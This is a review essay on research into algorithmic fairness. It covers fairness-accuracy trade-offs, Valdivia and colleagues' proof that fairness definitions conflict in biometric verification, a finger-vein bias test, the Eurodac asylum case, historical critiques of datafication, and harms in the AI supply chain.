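Recent experiments have mostly found that increasing fairness reduces accuracy, but by very different amounts. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports a trade-off on Adult, COMPAS, German and a survey of medical spending. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until fairness was weighted heavily, and the results for German were again erratic. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) compares several models on the same tasks. In one evaluation, three models removed 96 to 97% of the difference between groups in the share of positive predictions. Accuracy fell by 0.148 for logistic regression but only 0.010 for a random forest. On COMPAS, it fell by at most 0.035. The choice of model can evidently matter as much as the data, which is consistent with the difference between trees and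 logistic regression in 2020.

In some real programmes, the loss of accuracy from making a model fairer was too small to detect. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of cases. One was a mental health programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that could contact 500 people at risk of going back to jail. The others concerned housing inspections in San Jose, school dropouts in El Salvador and teachers' appeals for classroom funding.

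Accuracy meant the share of selected cases that really had the problem, and fairness meant reaching the same share of the cases in need in each group. Before any correction, the disparities ranged from 50% to 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each group, which greatly reduced the disparities and never changed accuracy by more than one percentage point. They suggest that short lists help because people just above and just below a high cutoff are about equally likely to need the service, so swapping some of them has little effect on accuracy. They expect a larger loss of accuracy where resources are less limited. Their result may not apply to pretrial detention, which has no fixed number of places to fill and where the main worry is false positives.

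In Johnson County, Rodolfa and colleagues trained many types of model with many settings, and all of them had large disparities before the correction. Choosing the fairest model would still have left a large disparity. This suggests a limit of the 2020 method, because a hyperparameter search can only choose among uncorrected models like these.

Fairness and accuracy can even improve together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, examined 26 million property sales in 2,844 US counties. Local assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax. When Smith and colleagues gave simulated assessment models more information about each property, accuracy usually improved, and when it did, the tax almost always became fairer too. Both can improve because the assessors' current estimates rest on sparse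 data and are far from the best possible.

This is compatible with a Pareto front. A county whose model is well short of the front can still improve on both measures, and better data can move the front. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off would appear once assessments were good enough.

Cruz and Hardt (2023) posed the most direct challenge to the 2020 method in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models, most of them on US census data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods. They gave each combination 50 random choices of hyperparameters on each task, partly to stand in for methods that look for fair models by tuning. Then they took the single most accurate model and set a separate cutoff for each racial group, relaxing the fairness requirement step by step. The resulting front matched or beat every other model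 they trained, on every task. They left out the COMPAS and German datasets because of flaws in the data.

The number of groups compared greatly affected the measured gap in error rates. In an income-prediction task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.16 when Cruz and Hardt compared two racial groups, and 0.38 when they compared four. The fronts from 2020 each cover only two groups, so they may make fairness look easier to achieve than it is.

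Cruz and Hardt still found a trade-off, but they traced it with one good model and some arithmetic, whereas Valdivia and colleagues trained about 15,000 models per run. A guided search might do better than 50 random tries, but it would have to beat cutoffs that are already close to optimal when the risk estimates are good. The hyperparameter search does have a clear advantage over separate cutoffs, which require knowing a person's race at the moment of decision, because it can work without that information.

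## From measuring fairness to questioning it, 2020 to 2026

Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas conceded in the 2021 version of their work that technology alone will not address social injustice, and they never presented their search as a cure for discrimination. Sánchez-Monedero had publicly raised similar doubts well before 2021, while also teaching the mathematics of fair classifiers.

Sánchez-Monedero listed several ways to repair an unfair classifier in *Justicia social, algoritmos y aprendizaje automático en la era del 'Big Data'* (2018), his slides for a talk given twenty months before the preprint. One way was to add the difference between two groups' errors to the error that training minimises. This combines accuracy and fairness into a single number, whereas the 2020 search kept them separate. He also asked there whether technical fixes take the politics out of the problem,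 and whether people should build some of these systems at all.

He had also studied companies that advertise their products as fair. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) used patents, white papers and other public documents to examine three automated hiring systems on sale in the UK. One of them, Pymetrics, has candidates play games and scores how closely their traits resemble those of top performers in the job. The company checks the scores for differences by age, gender and ethnicity. It also applies the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the lowest group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. If 50% of men and 42% of women pass, for example, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool complies.

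Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues mainly objected that such a check leaves the rest of the hiring process unchanged. The employer still decides what a good worker is, often by looking at the people it already employs, and learns a great deal about applicants who cannot negotiate. They warned that bias mitigation could further inequality "under a banner of fairness". They also doubted that tools designed around US rules would meet the legal standards of the UK and the EU, where applicants have extensive rights over their personal data.

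Sánchez-Monedero was doing both technical and critical work before 2020, so disappointment with that year's experiments cannot have turned him into a critic. Cardiff University describes him as a computer scientist who joined Lina Dencik's DATAJUSTICE project and wanted to close the gap between social research and technology.

There is less evidence about Valdivia. The Oxford Internet Institute, where she now works, says she has a background in mathematics and combines quantitative with qualitative methods, but doesn't mention a change of mind. Neither of her two main critiques of fairness, from 2022 and 2023, cites the 2021 paper. Her colleagues may have influenced her, though she doesn't give this as a reason for her change of subject. In the 2022 critique, she and her co-authors thank Claudia Aradau for guidance and for sharing an archive of asylum rulings, and Martina Tazzioli, who then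 co-wrote the 2023 critique, for comments on drafts.

### Three definitions that conflict

Valdivia, Corbera Serrajòrdia and Swianiewicz (2022), in *There is an elephant in the room*, turned to biometric verification. A verification system computes how similar two samples are, such as two fingerprints, and accepts them as coming from the same person if the similarity is above a threshold. Engineers call a pair "genuine" if it really comes from one person and "impostor" if it doesn't.

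Valdivia and her co-authors translated three common definitions of fairness into these terms:

- Equalised odds: the system accepts the same share of genuine pairs in each group, and the same share of impostor pairs.
- Statistical parity: it accepts the same share of all pairs in each group.
- Predictive parity: among the pairs it accepts, the same share is genuine in each group.

Their proof uses Bayes' theorem. For a given group, let p be the share of all pairs that are genuine (the base rate), t the share of genuine pairs that the system accepts, and m the share of all pairs that it accepts. Then the share of accepted pairs that are genuine is

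t × p / m.

If equalised odds holds, t is the same in both groups. If statistical parity holds, so is m. The difference between the groups in the share of accepted pairs that are genuine is therefore

t × (p₁ − p₂) / m,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two base rates. This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if t is zero, in which case the system never recognises anyone. Otherwise predictive parity fails, so the three definitions cannot all hold.

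Suppose a system accepts 90% of genuine pairs and 10% of impostor pairs in both groups, and makes 1,000 comparisons in each. In the first group 500 pairs are genuine, so it accepts 450 of them and 50 impostors. In the second group 200 are genuine, so it accepts 180 of them and 80 impostors. The system satisfies equalised odds exactly, but it accepts 50% of pairs in the first group and 26% in the second. Of the pairs it accepts, 90% are genuine in the first group and only 69% in the second.

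The conflict is sharper than the proof suggests, because the first two definitions already exclude each other. If f is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts, then m = f + (t − f) × p. With equal t and f but different base rates, m can be the same in both groups only if t = f, and a system that accepts genuine and impostor pairs equally often is useless. A perfect system is not an exception, although Valdivia and her co-authors list it as one, because it accepts exactly the genuine pairs and so breaks statistical parity whenever the base rates differ.

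That makes statistical parity a strange requirement for verification, since a system could violate it without ever making a mistake. It also weakens the conclusion that "biometrics will be always biased". The proof shows that a system must fail at least one of three definitions when base rates differ, but not that it must make more mistakes about one group than another, which is what most people would understand by bias. The base rate here depends on which comparisons somebody chooses to make, so experimenters can equalise it in a laboratory test.

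### The finger-vein test

Valdivia and colleagues then tested four systems that recognise people by the veins in their fingers. Earlier researchers had compared the systems' similarity scores across groups and found no statistically significant bias. Valdivia's team couldn't get three of the four public data sets because the links were broken, so they used the fourth, which has 1,440 images from 60 people. About 54 of the 60 were European, three were East Asian, and three other categories had one person each. One of those categories was "Mulatto", a label from Spanish colonial slavery, which the team rightly criticise.

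They measured the relative difference between two groups at two thresholds and called anything above 5% unfair. The ranges below cover the four systems:

| | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold: share of pairs accepted | 32–43% | 13–48% | 7–45% |
| First threshold: share of accepted pairs that are genuine | 0–11% | 1–5% | 0–3% |
| Second threshold: share of pairs accepted | 0–3% | 1–9% | 1–7% |
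| Second threshold: share of accepted pairs that are genuine | 47–53% | 13–19% | 4–12% |

The first threshold is strict and accepts about one impostor pair in 1,000. At this threshold, predictive parity holds in all cases but one, statistical parity fails in every case, and equalised odds fails in nearly every case.

Valdivia and her co-authors contradict themselves about the second threshold. They write in one passage that predictive parity holds there and the other two definitions fail, but in the caption to the results, and again a paragraph later, they write that predictive parity fails. The numbers support the caption, since predictive parity fails clearly for age and gender and the other two definitions mostly hold.

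This second threshold seems to be so low that the systems accept almost every pair. Two of the systems, LBP and SIFT, work in different ways, yet they have identical differences in predictive parity for gender (19.19%) and for race (3.66%). This would be expected if both accepted almost every pair, because the share of accepted pairs that are genuine would then equal the share of genuine pairs in the test. The result illustrates the theorem, but with settings that nobody would use to check identities.

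The differences by race are also very unstable, as one would expect with only six non-Europeans in the data. At the strict threshold, the two groups' false-match rates differ by 199% for one system and by 0.07% for another. Even the largest difference, 421% between women and men, may be small in absolute terms, because it could mean rates of about 0.5% for one group and 0.1% for the other. Valdivia and her co-authors give no margins of error, but they acknowledge that they tested only one data set, which is too small to establish how finger-vein systems treat non-Europeans in general.

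### An accurate match and an unjust purpose

Valdivia and colleagues also make a political argument that doesn't depend on these results. They note that biometric systems are becoming more accurate and that their errors now differ less between groups, but ask how this helps people whom states identify in order to turn them away.

Their example is an Iraqi man of Kurdish origin who sought asylum in the UK. He said he had left Iraq in December 2017. But a search of Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database of asylum seekers and irregular migrants, indicated that German authorities had taken his fingerprints in Dresden in March 2016. He denied being that person. A tribunal refused his claim in May 2019, citing the match and other discrepancies in his story, and he appealed. The appeal judge compared the photograph in the Eurodac record with the man in court, called the evidence "unequivocal", and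 found that it made his entire account unreliable.

Nothing in the case shows that the match was wrong, or that Eurodac makes more errors about Kurds than about anyone else. The lack of such evidence is central to Valdivia and her co-authors' argument. The EU built the database largely to determine which country must handle an asylum claim, and under the Dublin Regulation that is usually the country where the person first arrived. EU citizens may move freely between member states, while asylum seekers generally may not. A system with equal error rates would enforce that difference just as well, and perhaps with more authority.

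Whether this is an injustice depends on a premise about borders that no experiment can test. Someone who thinks states may treat citizens and foreigners differently will not accept that the system's purpose is "to discriminate" in the objectionable sense. The claim that fairer biometrics will make refusals of asylum look legitimate is empirical, but the case gives it little support, because the judge trusted the match without any reference to fairness tests. If the match had been wrong, the system's error rate would have mattered a great deal to the man in court.

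### Separating discrimination from bias

A month before the biometrics paper appeared, Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero (2022) made the same argument more simply in *Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales*. They wrote this guide for AlgoRace, a Spanish group that brings an anti-racist perspective to debates about AI, and meant it for activists rather than engineers.

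In the glossary they define algorithmic bias as a process in which an algorithm gets different results for different demographic groups, and algorithmic discrimination as harm to a group that results from a technology together with its social, political and legal setting. Their example of discrimination without bias is fingerprinting. They write that it is not in itself biased against any group, but that in the EU it affects the rights of migrants differently from those of citizens. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that biometrics are always biased. The argument from discrimination is the better one, because it would still hold if a technical improvement removed every difference in error rates.

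The fourth chapter explains what a definition based on bias leaves out. It argues that COMPAS and similar cases first led people to reduce racial discrimination to statistical disparities in how algorithms perform. One problem is missing data. A hiring company may have records only of people who passed its first filters, so a comparison of error rates leaves out those it rejected earlier and those who never managed to apply online. The false-positive gap has the same limitation, since it covers only people already in the data.

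Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero also look at who uses these systems on whom. In their examples, governments assess benefit claimants, employers monitor workers, and police forces predict who will commit a crime, but the people subjected to these systems rarely have such tools themselves. They also discuss the low-paid workers who label training data, the mining of minerals for hardware, and the water that data centres use. They conclude that institutions discriminate, that talk of racist algorithms distracts from this, and that focusing too much on data and code can even help to legitimise a racist system.

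This broad definition is less precise than a narrow measure such as the false-positive gap. Two people with the same records will calculate the same gap, but it is much harder to say when a system's whole social setting makes it discriminatory, or what evidence would show that it doesn't. The guide lists questions to ask about a system but gives no criteria for concluding that it is not discriminatory.

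### Can data about people ever be fair?

In *Datafication Genealogies beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, Valdivia and Tazzioli (2023) extended the criticism to the time before computers. Datafication means turning people, their bodies and their conduct into recorded data that institutions can act on. Valdivia and Tazzioli argue that datafication can sort people into racial hierarchies without an algorithm, and even without a category for race.

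Their first case comes from the papers of Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics and helped to found modern statistics. Galton hoped to find racial differences in fingerprints. He divided 2,082 people into groups such as English, Welsh and Jewish, examined their prints, and concluded that no pattern was unique to any group. Although his attempt to classify races had failed, he still urged the authorities to use fingerprints in governing the British colonies, arguing that the inhabitants were often illiterate, looked alike to Europeans and could not be trusted.

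The second case comes from police archives in Nice. A form that French police used at the Italian border in 1940 had spaces for nationality, occupation, family details and fingerprints. Valdivia and Tazzioli found no racial categories in these records, but nationality could serve a similar purpose. In 1938, as Jewish refugees tried to reach France, the government began to require visas from Germans and Austrians, and later from Italians. British and Dutch travellers needed only a passport, and Swiss and Belgians only an identity card.

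The records also show how much expulsion depended on identification. In the 1960s the French could not send back Yugoslavs who had destroyed their passports. In a 1966 letter, police complained that people were throwing passports into the public toilet at the customs office, and said that closing it would lead to complaints.

This history is good evidence against one common remedy, deleting race from the data and assuming that the problem has gone. Valdivia and Tazzioli draw a much stronger conclusion, that datafication "intrinsically can never be fair" because its roots are discriminatory. That doesn't follow from two cases, which they chose because racial profiling is so obvious there. A technique can also outgrow its origins, and they themselves warn against assuming that data have the same function today as in the colonies. Near the end they limit the claim to data about human mobility,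 which states use to ration the right to move. That version is easier to defend, although it again depends on one's view of border controls.

ProPublica could compare black and white defendants only because the records included race. A general refusal to collect such data would leave many disparities in place and make them harder to prove. Valdivia and Tazzioli make no policy recommendations, so they don't say how they would deal with this problem.

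### Harm to people outside the data

Since 2024 Valdivia has concentrated on harms that arise before anyone uses an AI system. In *The Supply Chain of AI* (2024), she describes three months of fieldwork in Querétaro, a Mexican state with ten data centres and plans for 18 more. In 2006 the village of Maconí agreed to let the government pipe its water to the city and its industrial parks, in return for better infrastructure and drinking water. Seventeen years later the government had not kept its promise, and the village's water was running out.

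The agreement is older than the boom in data centres, so AI can't be the original cause, though new data centres add to the demand. No classifier has scored the people of Maconí, so they have no false-positive rate, and no measure of fairness based on a model's output would register what has happened to them. In *The supply chain capitalism of AI*, Valdivia (2025) therefore asks researchers to extend the idea of algorithmic harm to the whole line of production.

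Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, divide the AI supply chain into infrastructure, preparation (which includes labelling data), deployment and electronic waste. They note that bias and fairness have received far more attention than the harms of production. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Valdivia still works on fairness as the main convenor of its course on algorithmic fairness and accountability, while her current research concerns another trade-off, between AI's environmental harms and its social benefits.

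### What measurement can still do

The best reply to the critique is that measurement can show when discrimination is avoidable. US employment law uses such evidence. If a hiring test rejects one racial group much more often than another, the employer can defend it as necessary for the job. The applicants can still win if they show that a different test, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative, would serve the employer equally well with less disparity.

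A company can easily train thousands of models on the same data, and models with similar accuracy may treat groups quite differently. Legal scholars and computer scientists have recently argued that companies should have to look for a fairer model before they deploy one. A Pareto front is a natural way to present the results of that search. In the 2020 experiments, decision trees with the same error as COMPAS had about a third less unfairness on the test data. A defendant's lawyer could use this result to argue that part of COMPAS's racial gap did not improve its accuracy.

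Finding a fairer model shows that the gap was avoidable, but failing to find one proves little, because the search covers only some of the possible models. The 2020 trees are also an awkward example, since race was among their inputs, and an employer who takes race into account can break the law as well. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) call this a hiring paradox because companies risk sanctions whether they ignore an imbalance in their workforce or correct it. They propose a solution, although other scholars have often read *Ricci v. DeStefano* as ruling one out. The firefighter data in the 2020 experiments come from that lawsuit, which arose after New Haven threw out a promotion exam on seeing the results by race. Choosing a fairer model before anyone has taken the test is probably easier to defend, especially if the model doesn't use race.

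Much of the critique is compatible with this reply. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero use such evidence themselves. They cite an outside audit of VioGén, the Spanish police system that assesses the risk of gender violence. The audit counted 71 women who were killed between 2003 and 2021 after they had made a complaint and received no police protection, deaths that Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero label false negatives. They also describe a British tool for sorting visa applications, which the Home Office stopped using in 2020 after campaigners challenged it in court for giving some nationalities worse ratings. In both cases, critics needed to know how the system treated particular people before they could hold anyone responsible.

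The two views differ on whether the system should exist. Those who search for a less discriminatory alternative accept the employer's or the state's aim and look for a way to achieve it with less disparity, whereas Valdivia and Tazzioli question the aim itself. The classifier that flags nobody illustrates the difference. By the 2020 measures it is perfectly fair but useless, so a designer would discard it. At a border, such a classifier would never match anyone's fingerprints, so it would never give the state a reason to send anyone back. A person who thinks the border is unjust might well prefer it to every other model on the front.
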